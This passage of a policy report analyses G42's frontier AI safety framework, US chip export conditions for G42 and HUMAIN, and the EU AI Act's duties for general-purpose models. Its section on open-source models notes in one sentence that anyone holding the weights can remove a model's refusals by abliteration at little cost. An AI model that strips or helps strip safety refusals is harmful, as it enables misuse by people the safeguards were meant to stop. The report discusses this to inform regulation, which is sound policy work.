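| 1 | No new safeguards for catastrophic risks. Examples of basic measures are a published model description, a channel for reporting incidents and staff training. | No specific measures. G42 "may choose to open-source models". |
| 2 | Even a determined user should not reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks. G42 filters requests and answers, reviews stored conversations and releases the model in stages. | A malicious person or group should be highly unlikely to get the weights. G42 limits access by role and location, isolates the systems that hold the weights and stages test attacks. |
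| 3 | Safeguards should withstand sophisticated attempts at misuse. G42 adds anomaly detection, simulations and red-teaming with specialists. | Security should withstand concerted attempts at theft with state support. G42 adds encryption and requires several people to approve sensitive operations. |
| 4 | Safeguards should withstand concerted attempts at misuse with state support. G42 will choose the measures later. | Security should withstand concerted attempts at theft with state support. G42 will choose the measures later. |

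The framework has four levels of deployment and security measures. Reaching either threshold triggers Level 2 for both, but no threshold triggers Level 3 or 4. G42 promises to add a more advanced threshold, with stronger measures such as those at Level 3, once a model reaches an existing one. The company would therefore write the rules for its most dangerous models only after it had a dangerous model, which it would probably want to release.

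The top two security levels, 3 and 4, also have almost the same aim. If anything, Level 3 is slightly broader, because it protects "key algorithmic secrets" as well as weights. G42 will choose specific measures for Level 4 only when its models need Level 3, so Level 4 adds no extra protection for now.

G42 contemplates open release only at the lowest security level. It does not need a separate rule against releasing a more dangerous model's weights, because Level 2 aims to make theft by a terrorist group highly unlikely, and an open release would let such a group download the weights. G42 also designed its deployment safeguards on the assumption that its own systems remain secure, which an open release would defeat.

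If G42 followed its framework faithfully, it would have to stop releasing open weights once its models crossed either threshold. This is probably the strongest commitment in the framework, although G42 never states it prominently. It could be a considerable sacrifice for a developer whose government sees open models as a source of national prestige.

The framework's security levels address theft, so they do not cover a transfer that management has authorised, such as handing over a model at the request of the government of Abu Dhabi. This omission matters more at G42 than it would at most companies because its chairman is the UAE's national security adviser.

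### When G42 must restrict or pause

G42 must reach the necessary deployment and security mitigation levels before a model reaches the threshold. If it cannot reach the deployment level, the model's deployment "must be restricted". If it cannot reach the security level, it must pause "further capabilities development" of that model.

This is firmer than the press release, which left G42 free to choose the mildest response. The word "must" removes that choice once the company accepts that a level is necessary and that it cannot reach it. It also makes sense to treat the two failures differently. A company can keep a poorly filtered model away from customers, but a poorly secured model is dangerous as soon as it exists because someone could steal it.

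Under this wording, however, G42 could restrict the model either by withdrawing it from everyone or by offering it to fewer customers. In Seoul, by contrast, it had promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not bring the risk below its threshold. Stelling and colleagues scored G42's policy on stopping development at 25%. They wanted a pause whenever either kind of protection fell short, a procedure for carrying it out, and conditions for withdrawing a model already in use.

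It is also difficult for G42 to predict when a model will reach a threshold, which it must do to have safeguards ready beforehand. Stelling and colleagues found no safety margin for improvements made after training, such as better tools or prompts. A model could pass its last test comfortably and cross the threshold a few months later without any change to its weights.

### An example: a model that helps a novice

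Suppose G42 trains a new language model and wants to release its weights. If the model scores higher on the biology benchmarks than any outside model that is definitively below the threshold, G42 can no longer presume that it is safe and begins in-depth tests.

G42 then runs the laboratory trial with 80 volunteers who have taken only an introductory biology course. Half of them have the model's help, and all of them attempt a harmless procedure that requires similar skills to dangerous work. Without the model, 4 of 40 succeed. With it, 18 of 40 do. Researchers often call the difference "uplift":

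uplift = 18/40 − 4/40 = 45% − 10% = 35 percentage points.

Because the groups were so small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 17 to 53 points. The model clearly helped the volunteers, but the trial does not establish that they could have made a weapon. G42 has not said how much uplift would reach the threshold, so the governance board and the executive leadership committee receive the results without a number to compare them with.

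If G42 concludes that the model has reached the threshold, the model needs Level 2 deployment safeguards and Level 2 security, which should already be in place. G42 cannot publish the weights and still meet these requirements. It can offer the model through its own servers, with filters checking requests and answers, first to a small group of trusted users and then, after a thorough risk assessment, to others.

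If testers can still reliably get weapons advice out of the model, G42 must restrict deployment. If the weights are not secure enough, G42 must pause further development of the model. In either case, it must then add a more advanced threshold to the framework.

If G42 instead concludes that 35 points is not enough, the model stays at Level 1 and the company may release the weights publicly, which it could not undo. The same experiment could therefore lead to either a closely guarded model or an open release. The people deciding would be under pressure to choose the open release, particularly if they had already announced it.

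### Who makes the decision

In its press release, G42 promised "independent governance mechanisms", but the four people it named to the governance board were all its own executives. They were Andrew Jackson, chief responsible AI officer; Alexander Trafton, head of technology risk; Adele O'Herlihy, head of responsible AI; and Martin Edelman, general counsel. Jackson was also chief executive of Inception, G42's model-building subsidiary, so he was supposed to restrain dangerous models while also being responsible for producing successful ones.

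The board reviews G42's most capable models, investigates possible breaches and prepares a plan for responding to incidents. It refers serious breaches to the executive leadership committee, which also approves the board's proposed changes to the framework. The framework includes no explicit role in approving changes for G42's main board of directors, where Microsoft and Silver Lake have seats. By comparison, Anthropic's policy in force during 2025 required its board of directors to approve changes in consultation with a separate trust.

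An executive board is still useful because its members know the products, can get information quickly and have the authority to delay a release. Stelling and colleagues gave G42 90% for having such a body, a higher mark than it received on most criteria. But the board is part of management, so G42 should not have called it independent.

The outside checks are also weaker than the press release suggests. G42 said in the release that annual external reviews would "ensure compliance", but in the passage that METR quotes, their purpose is to ensure the framework's "adequacy". A reviewer could therefore find the text excellent while staff ignored it. G42 leaves compliance checks to annual internal audits, which it describes as independent, and seeks outside advice on its tests and safeguards only "as deemed appropriate".

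G42 also plans to share non-sensitive information about incidents with the relevant government bodies, which in Abu Dhabi are not clearly independent of the company. US conditions on chip exports could give outsiders more leverage over G42 than anything in the framework.

### How outsiders graded it

Stelling and colleagues graded all twelve frameworks that developers had published after the Seoul summit. They used 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment). One researcher scored the sections on finding, analysing and treating risks, a second scored governance, and two more checked the scores for consistency. The four areas count equally towards the total.

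| Framework | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Finding risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Median of all twelve | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

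G42 came third, ahead of several much larger companies, though every score was low. A company that combined the best existing commitment on each criterion would have scored 54%. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and that they measured the frameworks against an aspirational standard.

G42's rank depends heavily on governance. Averaging only the other three areas gives it about 20%, which would put it fifth, behind OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. In G42's case, a good description is also least reassuring in governance, because the study gives credit for having a committee or an audit even if the people involved are not very independent. G42 scored 90%, one of its best marks, for involving external auditors, which seems generous if the annual review covers only whether the text is adequate.

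Both favourable outside assessments of G42's framework come from organisations that helped shape it, which is a further reason for caution. SaferAI helped write the framework and then graded it, a conflict of interest that the researchers disclose several times. They also publish their reasons and quotations for each mark, so readers can check them. Even so, a company that takes SaferAI's advice is likely to do well on SaferAI's criteria. The same concern applies to METR, which advised G42 and later found all nine of METR's common elements in the framework.

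A grade from someone without that connection would be valuable, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), one of the best-known rankings, does not include G42. It covers eight American and Chinese developers, with overall grades from C+ to D−, and assesses more than written policies. SaferAI takes each framework at face value in its study and warns that a developer may not do what it has promised, citing xAI, which released a model without the documentation it had committed to provide.

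### What G42 has done since

G42 planned to introduce the framework in three phases. In the first six months, it would set up governance, basic security and definitions of dangerous abilities. From six to twelve months, it would expand its safeguards, red-teaming and monitoring. After a year, it would turn to continuous improvement, new safety technology and more work with outsiders. If the schedule started at publication, the second phase began in August 2025 and the third in February 2026. The phases list activities but no measurable results, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether G42 has completed them.

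On the day it published the framework, G42 launched one of the tools it had promised, the X-Risks Leaderboard, which compares models' risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology using a set of tests from Inception. A public comparison is helpful, particularly if it includes other companies' models. But the leaderboard corresponds most closely to the first stage of G42's own testing, and it cannot replace the in-depth trials needed to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

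G42 does not appear to have revised its framework as of May 2026. METR's March and December 2025 editions quote the same wording for G42's thresholds. METR's December list of policies gave the latest update for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but only a publication date for G42. In May 2026, G42's download page offered the framework without mentioning a new version. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), by contrast, had reached version 3.1 in April 2026.

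By leaving its framework unchanged during 2025, G42 at least avoided weakening its commitments, which Stelling and colleagues found some companies had done when revising theirs. However, G42 also left obvious parts of the text unfinished, including the missing autonomy threshold and the undefined Level 4 measures, even though it had more than a year to work on them.

It is less clear whether G42 has kept its promises to publish a transparency report and have an external review each year. Both would have first been due around February 2026 if G42 counted from publication. Its download page in May mentioned neither, but G42 could have released them elsewhere, and it never explicitly promised to publish the review. The six-monthly reports on its models are even harder to check because they are intended only for readers inside the company. At least three should exist by December 2026.

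The models that G42 has released with MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, would be a good test of the framework. K2 Think, a reasoning model from September 2025, is the clearest case because G42 took part in the release. It came out after the framework's first six months, by which time the governance and basic security should have been ready. It is unclear whether G42 put the model through the framework's tests. The testing rules refer to "our models", which could include joint releases or leave their testing to the university.

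Even applying the framework carefully might not have required much. If K2 Think scored below an outside model that someone had already cleared, G42 could have presumed K2 Think was safe and released it at Level 1. A short statement naming the comparison model and giving both models' benchmark scores would be useful evidence. G42 could publish it without revealing anything dangerous, and outsiders could then repeat the comparison.

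G42's framework is less likely to cover the later K2 Horizon models, because MBZUAI released them under its own name. A frontier model from Abu Dhabi could come from G42, MBZUAI or TII, but G42's thresholds would clearly apply only to one from G42.

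## American export conditions on chips for G42 and HUMAIN

G42's executives can loosen the company's own safety framework, but they cannot change the US export conditions on its chips. G42 and HUMAIN rely on advanced processors from American companies, mainly Nvidia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls the export of these chips. BIS can also regulate what happens to a chip after the first sale, including its transfer to another user in the same country.

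Export conditions could therefore provide the outside enforcement that the Gulf developers' own commitments lack. So far, though, the published conditions mostly cover who receives and uses the chips, and very little in them concerns the models trained on those chips.

### Microsoft's agreement with G42

G42 announced its break with Chinese suppliers in late 2023 and said it was selling its investments in China, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*. Microsoft announced its investment in G42 in April 2024.

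Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 came with an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". The name is misleading because the parties are Microsoft and G42, not governments. Microsoft (2024) said the companies developed the agreement in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments, and CRN's *Microsoft To Invest $1.5B In UAE AI Developer G42* also describes it as binding the companies to each other.

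According to Microsoft's summary, the companies agreed to apply "world-class best practices" to the secure and responsible development and deployment of AI, and to comply with American and international laws on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity. The agreement is the only one of the American arrangements whose published description covers how G42 develops its models.

The summary does not specify any dangerous capability, test or condition for releasing a model. Best practice arguably now includes testing for biological and cyber risks, since the leading developers do it, but only the two parties can insist on that reading. Microsoft could argue for it through its seat on G42's board, but as a shareholder it would lose money if a strict interpretation delayed a profitable product.

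### The 2025 agreements and the first chip licences

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have introduced worldwide licensing for advanced chips and export controls on some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

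President Trump toured the Gulf that same month and replaced the general rule with agreements between governments. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership" and a planned 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, with G42 leading a consortium of American partners. The United States agreed to a separate AI partnership with Saudi Arabia.

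The first large licences followed in November 2025, during the Saudi crown prince's visit to Washington. They allowed G42 and HUMAIN to each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security would monitor compliance.

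The department did not spell out its "security and reporting" requirements. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (January 2026) included publicising them among its policy considerations. The requirements might include model testing, but the phrase more naturally suggests guarding the buildings and networks, accounting for the chips and disclosing who uses them. Varma's *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports* quotes a G42 statement calling the approval "a defining moment".

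The licence covered about 6% of the 600,000 Nvidia chips that HUMAIN planned to buy. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE and Saudi*, notes that the company had announced this plan earlier the same day.

Even so, 35,000 chips could train a far larger model than anything the Gulf has released. Suppose G42 used all of them for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. If each could perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the training run achieved 40% of that speed, the total would be

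35,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

This is about a hundred times the estimate given earlier for the largest K2 Horizon model. A developer needs more than compute to build a frontier model, but a shortage of licensed chips no longer explains why G42 is so far behind.

### What changed in 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the Emirates into a more trusted group of countries and approved some buyers there by name. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) contains the full rule. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can now receive advanced chips without applying for a licence each time, as can eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

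This did not end licensing, as the National Law Review noted in correcting some reports. Other companies in the Emirates still need a licence or an approval of their own. A shipment is licence-free only if BIS has approved both the final recipient and every end user.

Emirati government agencies are also exempt, but state-owned corporations and the agencies' contractors and grantees are not. The Technology Innovation Institute might qualify, since it is a government research centre. MBZUAI, the university behind K2 Horizon, has a weaker case and may have to rely on an approved company's machines.

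G42's approval has an expiry date, unlike those of the eight American companies. It expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and to keep it G42 must either "become" a US company by then or apply again. The rule does not define what becoming a US company involves. The requirement may explain why G42 was considering selling shares to American investors, as Al Bayan relayed five days after the rule took effect.

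HUMAIN gained nothing from the July rule, which applies only to the Emirates. It still depends on individual licences.

In November BIS tightened control over remote access, through which a Chinese company could rent chips in Abu Dhabi over the internet instead of importing them. The new rule requires a licence to export or transfer chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also applies when a data centre changes its use of chips it already has.

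"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. A GB300-class processor can perform roughly 15,000 trillion four-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 60,000. The limit is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 chips.

The limit is low for a company with tens of thousands of chips, and BIS applies it to the combined total of data centres that work as a linked system. G42's approval does not exempt the company from the limit, because the July rule kept restrictions on particular uses and users in force.

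| Arrangement | Main published terms | Terms on testing or releasing models |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 agreement, 2024 | Trade and security compliance, responsible AI | General reference to best practices |
| Licences for G42 and HUMAIN, November 2025 | Number of chips, security, reporting | None published |
| Rule for the Emirates, July 2026 | Approved recipients and users, expiry date for G42 | None |
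| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Computing for Chinese-owned customers | None |

The November rule also formally abolished the Diffusion Rule's export category for model weights. That category came closer than the chip rules to regulating models themselves, but BIS never enforced it.

G42 would need an American licence to rent 300 of its best chips to a Chinese retailer for a customer-service chatbot. But it could use 30,000 of them to train a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and then publish the weights, without breaching any export term that BIS has made public. Releasing the weights would breach G42's own framework, whose stricter security levels rule it out, but BIS does not enforce that framework.

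### Who will use the data centres

G42 and HUMAIN develop AI and also build computing capacity, much of it for American tenants. The first part of the Abu Dhabi campus, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with American partners for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Two buildings, totaling 200 megawatts, were complete by early December 2026, according to *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026).

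Six people told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising the 5-gigawatt plan after the war with Iran (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). The UAE now intends to build smaller, hardened sites in different places instead of a single campus of ten square miles, according to Stan's *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (2026).

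In October 2026 HUMAIN announced its latest project, up to 84 megawatts of new capacity with Nvidia, of which 50 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). That would leave at most 34 megawatts, or 40%, for HUMAIN's own models and its other customers.

HUMAIN plans to install about 27,000 processors in the same project, which works out to roughly 3.1 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, the two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi could run about 64,000 chips, and the whole of Stargate UAE about 320,000. These rough figures indicate how much capacity might become available if G42's tenants left, but they don't show how much G42 can keep for itself.

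Whether G42 could take over a tenant's chips would depend on who owned them and when the tenant left. If OpenAI or Oracle owned the chips, handing them to G42 would count as a transfer within the country. G42's approval covers such a transfer until 6 April 2027. After that, G42 would need a new approval or a licence, which the US government could refuse.

If G42 owned the chips and rented them out, it could probably switch them to its own training runs without asking anyone. The July rule does not reserve any chips for tenants, although the unpublished licence requirements might. American officials who approve a data centre because an American company will use it could therefore end up supplying chips to a Gulf developer.

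### HUMAIN's safety documents and Gulf law

HUMAIN had no safety framework on METR's December 2025 list, though it may have published one since. Its business is now large enough to need one. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) describes how HUMAIN went from launch to preparing for a possible stock-market listing in sixteen months, and how it built a chatbot, computers and business software around its Arabic model, Allam.

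A framework like G42's would cover only part of what HUMAIN does. As a host, HUMAIN would also need to say how it protects its tenants' model weights from theft and what it would do if a tenant trained a dangerous model. A tenant such as xAI has its own framework, but HUMAIN is responsible for the data center where it trains.

Domestic law did little to fill these gaps. As of 2025, neither the Emirates nor Saudi Arabia had a general AI law comparable to the EU's, or a legal duty to test advanced models for catastrophic risks before release. Both had data-protection laws, which cover personal information in training data but not a model's ability to help with weapons. They also had statements of principle, such as the Emirates' 2024 charter on developing and using AI and the Saudi data authority's ethics principles. Either government may have legislated since, as both can act quickly.

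### How much leverage Washington has

G42's break with China is good evidence that dependence on American chips can change a Gulf developer's behaviour. The company gave up suppliers and investments, a much larger sacrifice than publishing a policy. BIS also has practical ways to check compliance. It keeps an export control officer in the Emirates and can consider a company's record when deciding on an application.

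Washington could use the same power to make models safer, apparently without a new law. BIS judges applications from companies in the Emirates case by case, according to American national security and foreign policy interests, and a model that helps terrorists build weapons affects national security. When G42's approval comes up for renewal in April 2027, BIS could renew it only if an outside body tests G42's most capable models before G42 releases their weights.

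However, the American government has given no sign of wanting this. When it eased the rules for the Emirates in July, it cited their status as a Major Defense Partner and their support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026). The rule adds that Emirati investment in the United States exceeds $1 trillion. The Commerce Department presented the 2025 licences as promoting "American AI dominance", and the Middle East Institute likewise argued that the United States should build more computing capacity in the Gulf to outscale China.

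Critics suspect private interests also played a part. In a July rule, BIS promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency from a company linked to President Trump's family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for the commerce secretary to testify. Nothing in the rule proves that the investment influenced it, but the episode makes it harder to treat American approval as a sign that a developer is safe.

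The conditions also change often. BIS issued the July rule without public consultation, and it took effect four days before its official publication. Members of Congress want firmer controls and have proposed adding several chip bills to the annual defence act. Hancock cautions that Congress has limited direct power because the executive branch grants the licences. Hancock interviewed Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment after Jensen Huang left as head of Nvidia. Winter-Levy expected the company to honour its Gulf contracts and check more closely how customers use its chips.

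A second supplier would not necessarily free the Gulf developers from these controls. HUMAIN already has systems running on AMD chips, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. That protects it if Nvidia runs short or changes its strategy, but AMD is American too, and BIS controls its exports. Only a competitive supplier outside American control, most likely a Chinese one, would weaken Washington's position substantially. G42 would then have to weigh the new chips against losing its American ones, a loss that would matter less as the Chinese chips improved.

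Washington also has less leverage over chips that a developer already has. Refusing new exports would limit the developer's future models, but it could keep training on its installed chips for years. If private investment in American AI collapsed, Nvidia and AMD would lose many of their best customers at home and would probably press Washington to allow more sales to the Gulf. It would then be difficult to introduce a safety condition that no administration had imposed when demand was strong.

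## What the EU AI Act requires of general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models in two tiers. Every provider must document its model and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of models that carry systemic risk must also test them for large-scale dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

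*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the Act in July 2026. It mainly gives companies more time to prepare for the Act's separate rules on "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Steptoe, it does not suspend or delay the duties on general-purpose models.

The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for AI products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains. French authorities therefore have less say over Mistral's own chatbot, which is helpful because the French government supports the company so openly.

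### The duties in each tier

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that others can build into many products. Because this is hard to measure, the Commission's guidelines offer a rule of thumb that a model counts if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The guidelines treat models that turn text into images or video in the same way, so Black Forest Labs' image models can also qualify. Training the largest K2 Horizon model took an estimated 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, thirty times the threshold.

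| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary open-source model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign providers | Yes | No | Yes |
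| Evaluation, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its equipment | No | No | Yes |

The first four duties come from Article 53, and the duty to appoint a representative comes from Article 54. A developer could meet all of them and still release a model that helps people build weapons. Article 53 requires developers to give regulators and customers information about a model, but it does not require them to look for dangerous abilities or withhold a model that has them.

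Article 55 contains the last four duties. The provider must evaluate its model with up-to-date methods, including tests that try to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of these risks, including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, violations of fundamental rights, loss of human control over models, and disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. The list is broader than G42's framework, which leaves out loss of control.

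Article 55 requires the provider to reduce the risk but does not specify how far, and it sets no level of risk at which the provider must stop. The voluntary Code of Practice supplies much of the missing procedure.

### How a model enters the upper tier

The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes the July amendments, shows no change to this figure. The threshold makes it much harder for a developer to argue, as it can under the Seoul commitments, that it is behind the frontier and therefore has no obligations.

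The total must include the computing that developers use for initial training, later fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data.

Because the threshold is fixed while the frontier keeps advancing, it covers models that are further and further behind the leaders. This makes it considerably better suited to sovereign developers than the Seoul text. They can come under the strictest duties well before they catch up, and nobody has to announce that they have reached the frontier.

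The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure:

1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that its model will meet it. Developers reserve computing power well before they start training, so they often know in advance, as the legislators noted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*.
2. The provider may argue, in the same notification, that its model is an exception and carries no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
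3. The Commission decides. If it finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the upper tier.
4. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk and keeps it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The criteria include the model's benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and reach. The law presumes a high impact on the European market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU, according to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation, but must give new reasons.

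Designation could matter for a model that is much stronger in some areas than in others. For example, Mistral Large 4's high cybersecurity ranking would be relevant evidence for designation even if the model had been trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

### The threshold applied to Mistral Large 4

Mistral has published some of the figures needed to place its model. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell processors, and 49 billion of its 1 trillion parameters are at work on any one token. With the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, the model would reach the threshold after

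10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 49 billion) ≈ 34 trillion tokens.

The hardware gives a second way in. Suppose each processor can perform 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training achieves 35% of that speed. Together they would perform

3,800 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second,

and reach 10²⁵ in about 3 million seconds, or 35 days. The table applies both estimates to training runs of different lengths.

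| Training text | Estimated compute | Share of the threshold | Time on 3,800 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens | 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 44% | 15 days |
| 22 trillion tokens | 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 65% | 23 days |
| 34 trillion tokens | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 100% | 35 days |
| 50 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 147% | 51 days |

The assumed chip speed is reasonable for 16-bit arithmetic on this generation of processors, but Mistral has not specified the exact version of the chip or the precision it used. Eight-bit arithmetic is about twice as fast and would cut the 35 days to 17. If training achieved only 25% of the peak speed, the cluster would need 49 days. Under any of these assumptions, Mistral had enough hardware to cross the threshold in less than two months.

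Outsiders cannot tell from these figures whether Mistral Large 4 crossed the threshold. Mistral's launch announcement does not give the number of tokens, the length of the run or the total compute. The 22 trillion tokens in the table are what MBZUAI used for most of the K2 Horizon models, and a similar amount would leave Mistral Large 4 well short of the threshold after the first stage of training. Later training could then have taken it over, particularly reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards success. Mistral can tell whether the model crossed the threshold because it has the training records.

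There would be much less doubt about whether a model crossed the threshold if G42 made a serious attempt to train one at the frontier. Using all 35,000 of the chips that the US government licensed in November 2025, at 40% of their peak speed, G42 would cross the threshold in a little over three days.

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Article 51 requires it to adopt delegated acts when the figure no longer reflects the state of the art, and these take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, a training run on Mistral's 3,800 chips would take almost a year to reach it, while one on G42's 35,000 would take about 33 days. A higher threshold has a reasonable technical case, since a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP is less exceptional than it was in 2024. But European governments would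 know that the change would help Mistral before it helped the American laboratories.

### Foreign developers

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether they are based in the EU or elsewhere. G42, TII and HUMAIN therefore have the same basic duties as Mistral when they offer a model in Europe. Offering a model as a free download can also count as placing it on the market.

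The law covers a model only if it is supplied as part of a commercial activity, though the supply can be free. A government research centre such as TII or a university such as MBZUAI might argue that it publishes models for science, not commerce. It is unclear whether the AI Office would accept this, especially for models that a government promotes as national achievements.

Foreign providers must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they release a model there. The representative keeps the documentation for ten years, answers the AI Office's questions and cooperates with its enforcement. If the provider is breaching its obligations, the representative must resign and tell the AI Office why. This gives regulators a contact inside the EU, although the representative has no control over how a laboratory in Abu Dhabi trains its models.

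A Gulf developer can also choose not to offer its models in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU when it distributes a model, any company that still builds the model into a product for the EU market takes on the provider's duties. Staying out of the EU would do much more harm to Mistral, whose customers and political support are European, than to a developer that mainly serves Gulf ministries and companies.

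When xAI trains a model in HUMAIN's data centre, HUMAIN is only the host. Hosting the training does not make HUMAIN the model's provider, so the provider's duties under the Act stay with xAI.

### Open-source models

To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the model. A licence that forbids commercial use does not qualify. If TII's or MBZUAI's models meet these conditions and stay in the lower tier, the Act requires little of their developers beyond a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, and they do not need to appoint an EU representative.

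Open models are exempt from the documentation commitments unless they carry systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). This limit on the exemption was a sensible choice by the legislators, because letting anyone download a dangerous model does not make it safer.

The Act is harder to apply to changes made after a model's release. Anyone with the model's weights can remove its refusals by abliteration, usually without becoming a provider under the Act. The Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model at the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, that would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas abliteration takes hardly any. The original provider therefore has to consider the risk of abliteration before release.

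### Military, research and older models

The Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Because the exclusion depends on purpose, state ownership alone does not exempt a developer. If Mistral sold the same model to banks and to an army, the Act would still cover the civilian version. It would probably not cover a model that Mistral built only for an army.

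This could become a large gap if governments provided most of the money for frontier AI. A ministry that paid for a model might well want it for defence first, and the AI Office would have no authority over that use. Outsiders may find it especially hard to distinguish commercial from security work at G42, because its chairman holds a government post.

The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models at this stage, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* shows. A developer can therefore train a very capable model and use it for its own research, at least for a time, without clearly owing the duties in Article 55. This is in some tension with the rule that a provider must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will cross the compute threshold, which may be before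 training starts.

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. This grace period covers Jais, Falcon 3 and Falcon-H1, but not the K2 Horizon models or Mistral Large 4, which came out in the autumn of 2026.

### Powers and fines

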